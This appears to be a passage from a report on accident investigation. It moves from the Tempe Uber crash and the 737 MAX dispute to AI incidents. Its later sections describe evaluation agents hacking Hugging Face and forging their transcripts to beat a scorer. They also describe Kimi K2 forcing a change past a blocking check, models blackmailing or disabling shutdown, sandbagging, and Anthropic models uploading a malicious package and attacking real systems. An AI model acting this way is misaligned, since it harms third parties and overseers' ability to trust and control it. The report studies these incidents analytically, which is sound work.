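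Separating facts from analysis also let the public learn the facts before the board reached its conclusions. On November 6, 2019, nearly two weeks before the board adopted its report, Fortune (2019) reported from NTSB material that Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

### How models of accidents shape the findings

The phrase "layers of safety redundancy", which recurs throughout the NTSB's analysis, reflects a model of accidents that the psychologist James Reason made famous in the 1990s. Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are "active failures", such as an operator looking at a phone. Others are "latent conditions" that may exist for months beforehand, such as a decision to save money by not having a second operator.

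Investigators who see accidents as failures of layered defenses look for missing or weak layers and tend to recommend adding more. They can easily overestimate how much an extra layer helps. Suppose three defenses each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if the same pressure to test faster weakens all of them, they could fail together almost as often as one of them fails alone.

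Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different model in 2004 that treats safety as a problem of control. An operator, a supervisor, a company and a regulator each have to keep something within safe limits, which requires accurate information about what it is doing. An accident can happen without any part breaking if one of them is wrong about this.

Leveson's model fits Tempe well because the driving system did what Uber had designed it to do. An investigator using the model would notice that the system reclassified Herzberg several times over four seconds without alerting the operator. Supervisors had little idea what operators were doing because they rarely watched the video, and Arizona did not require companies to explain how they managed the risks of testing. The NTSB criticized the poor supervision and the lack of state requirements, but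 none of its 19 findings mentions the missing alert. Nobody tested whether such an alert would have made the operator look up earlier or would have sounded so often that operators learned to ignore it.

In a 2009 study, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals. Every manual assumed that accidents happen when causes combine along chains of events, and specified which factors investigators should consider. They called the consequence "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Organizations then fix what the investigators found, so a factor missing from the manual can go unfixed.

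They studied manuals and did not give the same accident to teams with different accident models, so their work does not show how much the findings would change with the model. Some findings should hardly change. For example, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, whichever model investigators use. Because the NTSB published its facts separately, someone who prefers Leveson's model can reanalyze the crash without repeating the investigation.

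### Root cause analysis in health care

Hospitals adopted a simpler version of accident investigation, called root cause analysis. After a patient is harmed, a team works backwards, asking why each event happened, until it reaches a cause that seems fundamental. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) argues that the name encourages teams to look for one cause when there are usually several. It also notes that hospital teams often lack the time, training and independence of investigators in other industries.

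These analyses often end by telling staff to behave differently. Lea (2025), in *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, reviewed earlier research and found that recommendations tended to focus on individuals' behavior instead of underlying problems in the system. Researchers also disagreed about how to judge whether a recommendation was effective. Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 root cause analyses from one American academic hospital in 2017. Training was the most common remedy, and the same kinds of event kept happening. This is a poor sign for the training, though there might have been even more events without it.

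The opposite mistake is to keep asking why until the answer is always management, culture or regulation. After an accident, almost any company can seem to have had an "inadequate safety culture", especially to reviewers who know the outcome. The NTSB had a stronger case against Uber because it cited facts from before the crash that readers could check. For example, Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had never given the operator the drug tests that its own policy required.

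### When formal investigators disagree

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia led the investigation, and the NTSB took part because an American company had built the aircraft. Both found that a sensor had given false readings of the angle at which the aircraft met the air. Flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

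They disagreed about much of the rest. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed only MCAS, according to Airways. WTOP's *US officials criticize Ethiopian report on Boeing Max crash* (2022) reported that the NTSB agreed MCAS had pushed the nose down, but also criticized the pilots for "inadequate use" of other ways to control the aircraft and the airline for not training them properly.

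The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical problems that dated from the aircraft's production. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and broken off its vane. According to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings*, the Ethiopians answered that they had found no trace of a bird strike, such as a dead bird near the flight path. The NTSB replied that nobody had recovered the sensor and that the two sides had only partly searched for it, a week after the crash. If the search was that limited, the lack of traces is weak evidence against a bird strike.

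Under Annex 13, Ethiopia should have appended the comments it rejected to its report. The NTSB said that Ethiopia had omitted the agency's findings, and took the unusual step of publishing them itself. Each side had a possible reason to favor its own conclusion, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the United States had certified the aircraft. France's investigation bureau also criticized the Ethiopian investigation, according to AirlineRatings' *More Omissions In Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. Its criticism deserves some weight because France, home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus, had no obvious reason to protect Boeing.

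Some lessons hold no matter which account is right. Whether a bird or an electrical fault disabled the sensor, one false reading should not be able to make software repeatedly push an aircraft toward the ground. Lessons about factory wiring or pilot training are less secure because they rest on disputed findings. When any failure has two competing accounts, readers can test a lesson by asking whether it would still follow if the other account were true.

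### What formality secures

A formal procedure makes it more likely that someone preserves the evidence, that people with technical knowledge check the facts, and that a company under scrutiny does not write the conclusions. In Tempe, the procedure gave investigators the data to test the police chief's impression from a dark video and the operator's account of the last seconds. The operator had told the NTSB that the driving system's tablet was the distraction, but the tablet's records showed no interaction before the crash.

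Many aviation accidents still have no published final report. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that, over several years, the NTSB left it to the Federal Aviation Administration or others to gather evidence at the scene in roughly one in five fatal crashes.

Thorough investigations are also slow. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target, and Ethiopia's investigation took almost four years. Uber resumed testing on public roads, with changed software and two people in each car, 11 months before the NTSB published its findings on the Tempe crash. AI developers replace their models faster than that, so a final report on an AI failure could easily describe a system no longer in use. Publishing established facts early, as Annex 13 recommends doing within 30 days, would be especially useful for AI.

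Even an excellent investigation of one crash can't establish how often such crashes happen. The NTSB recorded that Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and that the company's fleet had been in 37 other crashes and incidents since September 2016. In 33 of these, another vehicle struck the test car. These figures help, but one death is too few to give a reliable rate, and Uber has since changed the software, the crews and the top speed.

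## One incident, several explanations: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

No accident board was responsible for investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face examined its own servers, while OpenAI examined its own agents and invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. Reporters and policy critics relied mostly on what these groups published. Everyone agrees that OpenAI's agents broke in, but they disagree about why, and each explanation suggests a different lesson.

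### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated.

Starting on July 8, some agents set up a new message board on the software service they shared. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on this board took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.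 Early on July 12, many of the agents suddenly stopped, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that their agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face's separate evidence matched this finding. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had kept the files.

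This settled who or what performed the action (actor attribution). Explaining why the action occurred (causal explanation) needs different evidence. For example, investigators can identify an intruder by matching credentials without learning what the intruder wanted.

### Five kinds of account

Hugging Face had the traces of the attack but not the agents' instructions or reasoning. On July 28 it published a technical timeline that *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) calls "extremely detailed". A company whose defenses have failed has some reason to stress how advanced the attacker was, but *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) points out that Hugging Face also admitted a failure of its own. Its security systems had connected the early signals but did not rate the alert serious enough to call the staff on duty.

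ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defense and for details of the hack that others could study.

OpenAI had more evidence than anyone else, but it also had the most to lose, and a company that sells AI models may benefit from news that they are powerful. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's July announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That criticism fits the two August reports less well, because in them OpenAI admitted that its training had rewarded some of the behavior behind the attack.

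Reporters had to explain the attack before much evidence about motive was public. In late July, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said the models had broken in "to steal the answers" to their test. A month later, Sabin led with OpenAI's missed warnings.

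Policy critics asked who should answer for the harm. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat it That Way* used the legal term "ultrahazardous", which describes activities so dangerous that whoever carries them out is liable for the harm even if they took care. Nguyen, Meyer and their Princeton colleagues, who listed OpenAI's June alert as "overridden", want attention to stay on the company's decisions.

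| Account | Access to evidence | Interests | Question asked | Cause named | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own servers and logs | Victim with failed defenses; wanted help from OpenAI | What did the intruder do and reach? | Autonomous agents, apparently looking for test solutions | Publish the details; fund cyber defense |
| OpenAI's technical report | Logs, agents' reasoning, training records and staff | Legal exposure, reputation and sales | How did it happen, and how can OpenAI prevent another? | Cheating, impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents and weak security controls | Stronger isolation and monitoring, changes to training, faster response |
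| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews | Future access to AI companies; wanted outside investigations to become normal | What did the agents do, and what reasons did they give? | Agents trying to beat a scorer, often on impossible tasks | None, because remedies were out of scope |
| Press | Company statements, interviews and some internal messages | Speed and readers' attention | What happened, and who should have stopped it? | Theft of answers; later, missed warnings | Usually none |
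| Policy critics | Mostly published accounts | Stricter accountability for AI companies | Who is responsible? | Failures of company safeguards | Corporate accountability, including liability without negligence |

The causes in the table depend partly on the question each group asked. The critics did not need to know what the agents were looking for, and the outside researchers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

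### The terms of the outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the web version of the report describes as Redwood Research's chief scientist, worked with them under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August.

OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 through July 13, and virtually all the transcripts the researchers saw dated from July 7 or later. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, of which it estimates it used about $400,000 worth.

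OpenAI allowed METR to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but could remove any other non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, although the private version had more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

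The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement excluded these subjects:

- whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
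- how the behavior arose in training and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its remedies

The researchers had no permission to assess the safeguards, so their silence about the safeguards is not evidence that these mattered less than the agents' motives. Someone who reads only this report could still easily conclude that the incident was mainly about motives.

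Critics have questioned whether METR can be independent of the companies it studies. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a security blogger's attack on an earlier METR brief, argued that assessments that aren't independent should circulate only as marketing material with a declared conflict of interest. METR is funded by donations, but it needs AI companies' cooperation for its work. It has worked with OpenAI and four other large AI companies on pilot risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

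Wijk and colleagues described this problem more specifically than their critic did. They wrote that they wanted to avoid discouraging AI developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. This incentive seems more likely to soften the tone of a report than to change a count of transcripts. It might also explain some of their praise for OpenAI, which they called "very forthcoming".

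They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, however, and they reached a different conclusion about why the agents attacked.

Their other main limitation was the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, read most of them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive in submitting harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent label. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but said they might not have caught them.

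The findings also depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to extend the investigation, whereas an NTSB investigator would not have needed an invitation to return. During the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then provided a much larger set. To check it, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and traced 99 of them to agents in the new set. They did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsifications, all apparently small tests. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published report would not have included this.

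### Three accounts of the motive

The simplest explanation is that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Platformer and Scientific American both reported that they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's hidden answers. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face's investigators thought the intruder had inferred that solutions were stored there. OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

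But within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw they were supposed to use. Many of them already had the answer but did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag.

OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. In its blog post, OpenAI called this a "failed metagame", meaning the agents had reasoned about how to satisfy their grader but had the wrong grader in mind. Some agents kept working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag.

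Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. When limited to one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

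Since 97 and 89 add up to far more than 100, most of these agents must have had both interests. The three explanations can also be parts of one line of reasoning. An agent wanted to pass and believed that the scorer would check its method. It thought Hugging Face might have either information about how the scorer worked or a worked solution to copy, and that either could help it get past the check. Its belief in this check, which did not exist, explains why an agent that already had the flag would continue.

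The press explanation was therefore more incomplete than wrong. The omission matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would have done little to discourage an agent trying to study the scorer. If OpenAI had told the agents that nobody would check their method, many might have submitted their flags and stopped. That could have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI would then have recorded a high hacking score that its models had earned by cheating.

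The difficulty of the tasks explains why so many agents looked for another route. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% are impossible to solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the unsolved 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Some of this difference may be due to time, because a stuck agent works longer and has more chances to find the board.

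All these accounts of motive rely on what the agents wrote while reasoning, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its behavior. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat such text as the agent's own account, which might be mistaken. The agents' actions support part of that account. Some agents risked their own chances of passing to run experiments and send the others information about the scorer, which is hard to explain if they only wanted the answers to their own tasks. These experiments took place on OpenAI's systems, though, so they are less direct evidence of why agents attacked Hugging Face.

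Many agents may have had no clear plan. The researchers found that agents often had only a vague hope of discovering something useful, and some joined because others had. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Misaligned models or failed safeguards

People who agree about the agents' goals can still disagree about what went wrong. OpenAI named four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting other agents' goals. It also acknowledged that some of its internal tests lacked the safeguards used on its public products.

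Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue that words such as "misaligned" and "rogue" obscure corporate accountability, and that the break-in came from ordinary failures of company safeguards. They prefer the term "AI model hazards". Owners are expected to control hazards, so the term keeps the focus on what OpenAI did.

Plenty of evidence supports their view, and none of it depends on a theory of what AI models want. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards or monitoring, it connected supposedly isolated agents to a service that could reach the internet, and its staff had seen earlier warnings. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove behavioral safeguards to measure what its models could do, but argues that OpenAI should then have relied more on other controls.

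An expert quoted by Scientific American also rejected the idea that the agent had "gone rogue", saying it had cheated while trying to do what it was asked. But cheating can be misalignment if the agent has reason to know that its developers would object. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often recognized that their own or other agents' actions were unintended. They found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted one.

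Failed safeguards can explain how the agents were able to act as they did, but not why they did so.

To test whether both explanations are needed, we can compare the agents on the message board, which worked under similar safeguards. More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined the attack, but a few declined, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling it "clearly unethical". So an agent's own choices made a difference even where the safeguards were weak.

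After the incident, OpenAI also tested safeguards by measuring how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym with and without the instructions and surrounding software from its public ChatGPT product. Adding them could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI made the measurement itself, and it tested the changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. It still suggests that the same kind of model would have been much less dangerous in a different setting.

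Both the models' dispositions and the weak safeguards therefore contributed to the incident. The NTSB similarly faulted both the operator and Uber in the Tempe case. Responsibility is harder to divide in the OpenAI case because the company also made the model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and later found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. If the model was misaligned, OpenAI also has to answer for its training decisions.

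The word "ordinary" is the weakest part of the Princeton argument. Unlike a toxic chemical leaking through a faulty valve, OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses, found some that the software's makers did not know about, and told one another about them. A safety engineer who thought of the agents as a passive hazard would probably underestimate how strong the safeguards had to be.

OpenAI's result with its product instructions also leaves open whether the instructions made the model safer or only hid the problem. In *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, Mowshowitz worried that the company was mistaking measures against the symptoms of misalignment for a reduction in misalignment. The difference would show up in situations the instructions did not anticipate, where a model that was only following them might still break in.

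The failure may also lie in how the agents interacted, a level between the single model and the company. The forum post *Safety's Second Way* takes this view, and complains that OpenAI was not monitoring for known risks of this kind. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognized that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. A developer that tested the first agent alone might have seen it stop and concluded that it was safe.

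### Which lesson follows from which explanation

Most of these explanations answer different questions about the same event, so several can be true at once.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Lesson it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agents wanted solutions | What did they hope to find? | Keep test answers out of reach |
| They wanted to understand the scorer | What else did they hope to find? | Watch for agents that investigate how they are graded |
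| They believed in a check that did not exist | Why did they continue when they had the flag? | Find out what agents believe about a test before trusting its results |
| Many tasks were impossible | Why did they look for another route? | Remove broken tasks and reward agents for stopping |
| The models were misaligned | Why did they go ahead when they knew it was out of bounds? | Change how developers train models |
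| Company safeguards failed | Why could they do it, and why did nobody stop them sooner? | Improve isolation, monitoring and the power to halt tests |
| The agents influenced one another | How did a few messages lead to an attack by 700 agents? | Test agents in groups as well as alone |

The explanations start to conflict when someone presents one as sufficient. A company that improved only its safeguards would still have agents looking for ways around them. OpenAI still had such agents after its repairs in early July.

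Better training alone would not be enough either. Suppose a developer trained its agents so well that only one in 1,000 would join an attack like this. Among 20,000 agents, 20 would still be willing, and they might persuade others. The main message board in July began with one agent asking for help.

The choice of explanation can also affect who is blamed and who pays. An AI developer may prefer to discuss misalignment, which sounds like a scientific problem shared by the whole field, while a critic who wants tighter regulation may prefer to discuss management. The liability rule that Tech Policy Press favors would partly avoid this dispute, because the company would have to pay for the harm whichever explanation was right. That would give the company a financial reason to find out what needed fixing, though its engineers would still have to identify the problem.

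In its technical report, OpenAI described the break-in as "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. If so, changing any one of the three might be enough to prevent a repeat. But several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore have been an outlier even though the behavior leading up to it was not. Wijk and colleagues, who were outside researchers, could not examine whether there was a broader pattern because their agreement excluded that question.

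### Who acted and why in 18 incidents

In this field, people often know who acted but not why. Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents involving AI agents that became public between February and September 2026. For each, they separately rated their confidence that an autonomous agent had performed the actions and their confidence in the stated reason. They rated their confidence in the reason "high" only if there was a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Their results have 16 entries because they grouped some related incidents.

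| Confidence | Entries by who acted | Entries by why |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 1 |
| Between high and medium | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 7 |
| Low | 1 | 8 |

They rated the Hugging Face break-in high for who acted and medium for why, and marked the explanation as contested. They gave the same two ratings to incidents in which several of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during hacking exercises. In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion. This changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents but not its view of which models were responsible.

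Confidence about the reason is high for only one entry, in which software agents kept prices high without agreeing to. That entry comes from economic experiments, where researchers could control the conditions.

The ratings for who acted are high partly because of how Lemieux and Abouzeid chose their cases. They required a first-hand source, and most entries rely on a developer's own disclosure. A developer that publishes an incident has usually already traced it to one of its models, and an incident that nobody could trace would probably never have made the list. The low ratings for why they acted are harder to attribute to selection, because developers had the logs and the models' written reasoning in most of these cases and often still could not establish the cause.

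The only entry involving an agent in public use is the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, which received low ratings on both counts. The person who had been running the agent later came forward anonymously, so it is unclear how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. Anyone who cites the case as an example of an AI system coercing a human has to settle that question before asking about the motive.

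## Testing an explanation by running the model again

AI investigators can often test an explanation of a failure by running the model again. If someone has kept the model and a record of its situation, they can rerun it from the moment before the failure hundreds of times. They can also change one feature of the situation and check whether the model still does the same thing. The Tempe investigators could not do this with the car's operator. Volvo could simulate its brakes, but nobody could repeat the drive with the same operator and no phone to see whether Herzberg would have survived.

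A replay is a run of the model in such a reconstruction. Model forensics, the wider effort to establish why a model did something, relies heavily on replays. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 forum post accompanying a research paper on the subject, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough, but one that meant to escape monitoring would probably find a way around the filter. The post calls the first case a mistake and the second misalignment.

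### From a transcript to an experiment

A replay that can separate two such explanations takes five steps:

1. Preserve the transcript, the files as they stood at the time, and the exact version of the model.
2. Read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations.
3. Work out what each explanation predicts, and look for a point on which the predictions differ.
4. Change the one feature of the situation that bears on that point.
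5. Run both versions many times and compare how often the behavior occurs.

Suppose the freight company kept everything needed to run the agent again. The agent mentioned only the test database in its reasoning, which suggests that it confused the two names. But it may have correctly identified the live database and deleted it anyway to free up space. The investigator gives the live database a clearly different name and runs the agent 100 times with each set of names. If the agent deletes live data in 60 runs with the old names and 2 with the new ones, confusion explains most of the deletions. If the counts are 60 and 58, the investigator needs another explanation.

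The fifth step needs many runs because randomness in a model's output can lead to different actions from the same starting point. If a model misbehaves 13% of the time, an investigator who runs it 20 times has a 6% chance of never seeing the misbehavior.

### Kimi K2 and the blocked change

That 13% comes from the forum post's main example, which involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers gave it a routine programming job. It had to set up an automatic check that looks for a certain kind of error whenever someone saves a change to a software library, and then save one small file. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked Kimi's own change. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by pushing its change through anyway, which it did in 13% of runs.

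In its reasoning, Kimi often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and it sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers therefore tested the hypothesis that Kimi was being lazy. If it was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate of shortcuts fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors.

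Kimi might instead have misunderstood the job and thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have recommended that when asked what somebody else ought to do in the same position, but it never did.

The researchers then looked for signs that Kimi knew the developer would disapprove. They expected a model that knew this to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the shortcut. If Kimi was hiding something, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors, but the researchers never saw this pattern.

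They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have recognized the choice of review as a test or found the choice confusing, or it might have been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

The test for hiding is also stricter than the post's own definition of misalignment, which requires only that the model knew it was violating the user's intent. An employee who openly skips a tedious task still knows what the boss wanted. Kimi's answers about what somebody else should do suggest that it could tell what the user wanted, so the result that rules out a misunderstanding also gives some support to a mild form of misalignment. The replays are clearer evidence of what caused the shortcut than of whether it counts as misalignment.

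### Alarming behavior with ordinary explanations

The post lists ten cases in which a model seemed to have a sinister motive until somebody investigated. One concerns blackmail. Hopman and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 in a scenario where it faced deletion, and it blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. The prompt had told it to analyze its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Macar and colleagues separately found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

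The model blackmailed people in 86% of runs with one particular sentence in the prompt, and in 18% without it. Someone who heard only the 86% would probably conclude that the model badly wanted to survive, but the difference casts doubt on that motive. Even so, the sentence was a request for analysis, not blackmail, and a rate of 18% without it is still alarming.

In the shutdown case, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found a more reassuring explanation: the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, the behavior disappeared.

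In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers inserted fake defamatory material about Anthropic, its maker, into the real ones. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, and that it had been trained to ignore such text. The model had seemed to be protecting the company. When the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a math test, it had often read a document describing the consequences of a high score as an instruction to do badly. It had seemed to be underperforming on purpose to avoid those consequences.

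These cases show that we can't infer a bad motive from a bad action. They don't show how often alarming behavior turns out to be innocent, because they were chosen to make the point, as the post openly states. An explanation can also involve no plot against humans and still describe a dangerous system. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed any concern about risk. Anthropic has since classed reckless actions by the same model as a form of misalignment.

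### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic reached that view after first accepting a more innocent explanation for a serious set of incidents. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during three hacking exercises. Each exercise required the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

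In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its login credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. In the second case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into neighboring systems.

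Forkast reported that Anthropic at first described the incidents mainly as an operational failure, saying the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation as fact, writing that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

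This was a sensible first hypothesis. A model that is told it has no internet access, and believes it, has some reason to think that anything resembling the internet is fake, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and reading what a model wrote takes much less time than running experiments on the model.

On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a deeper analysis was under way. Nine days later, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that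 justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Several experiments on Mythos 5 led to this change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly treated incoming information as a sign of the real internet in only three places, or about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize the evidence but seldom did so while pursuing the task.

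Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload. When researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have led to fewer attacks.

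The belief still mattered, however. When researchers added a line stating that the system was a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never carried out the original upload, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model would stop if the evidence left no doubt, but it used any remaining doubt as a reason to continue.

A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity can outweigh an earlier instruction.

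Replays of the research model show that a single transcript can mislead. In the original incident, the model recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. That transcript alone would reasonably suggest that the model respected such limits once it noticed them, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If whatever made it continue once made it continue every time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

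Researchers also told the same model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. It then always gave up within four turns of losing its target. This is useful evidence for offering that option, since the researchers tested this remedy directly.

The July explanation had never fitted Opus 4.7 well, because the model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic first explained all three incidents in the same way, but one model discounted evidence, another tested the evidence and misread it, and Opus 4.7 never checked whether it had permission.

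The September explanation deserves more weight than the July one because it draws on experiments that do not depend on the model's account of itself, and because it is worse for Anthropic's reputation. It is still incomplete, since Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic withdrew its account of why the models attacked, but it still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet.

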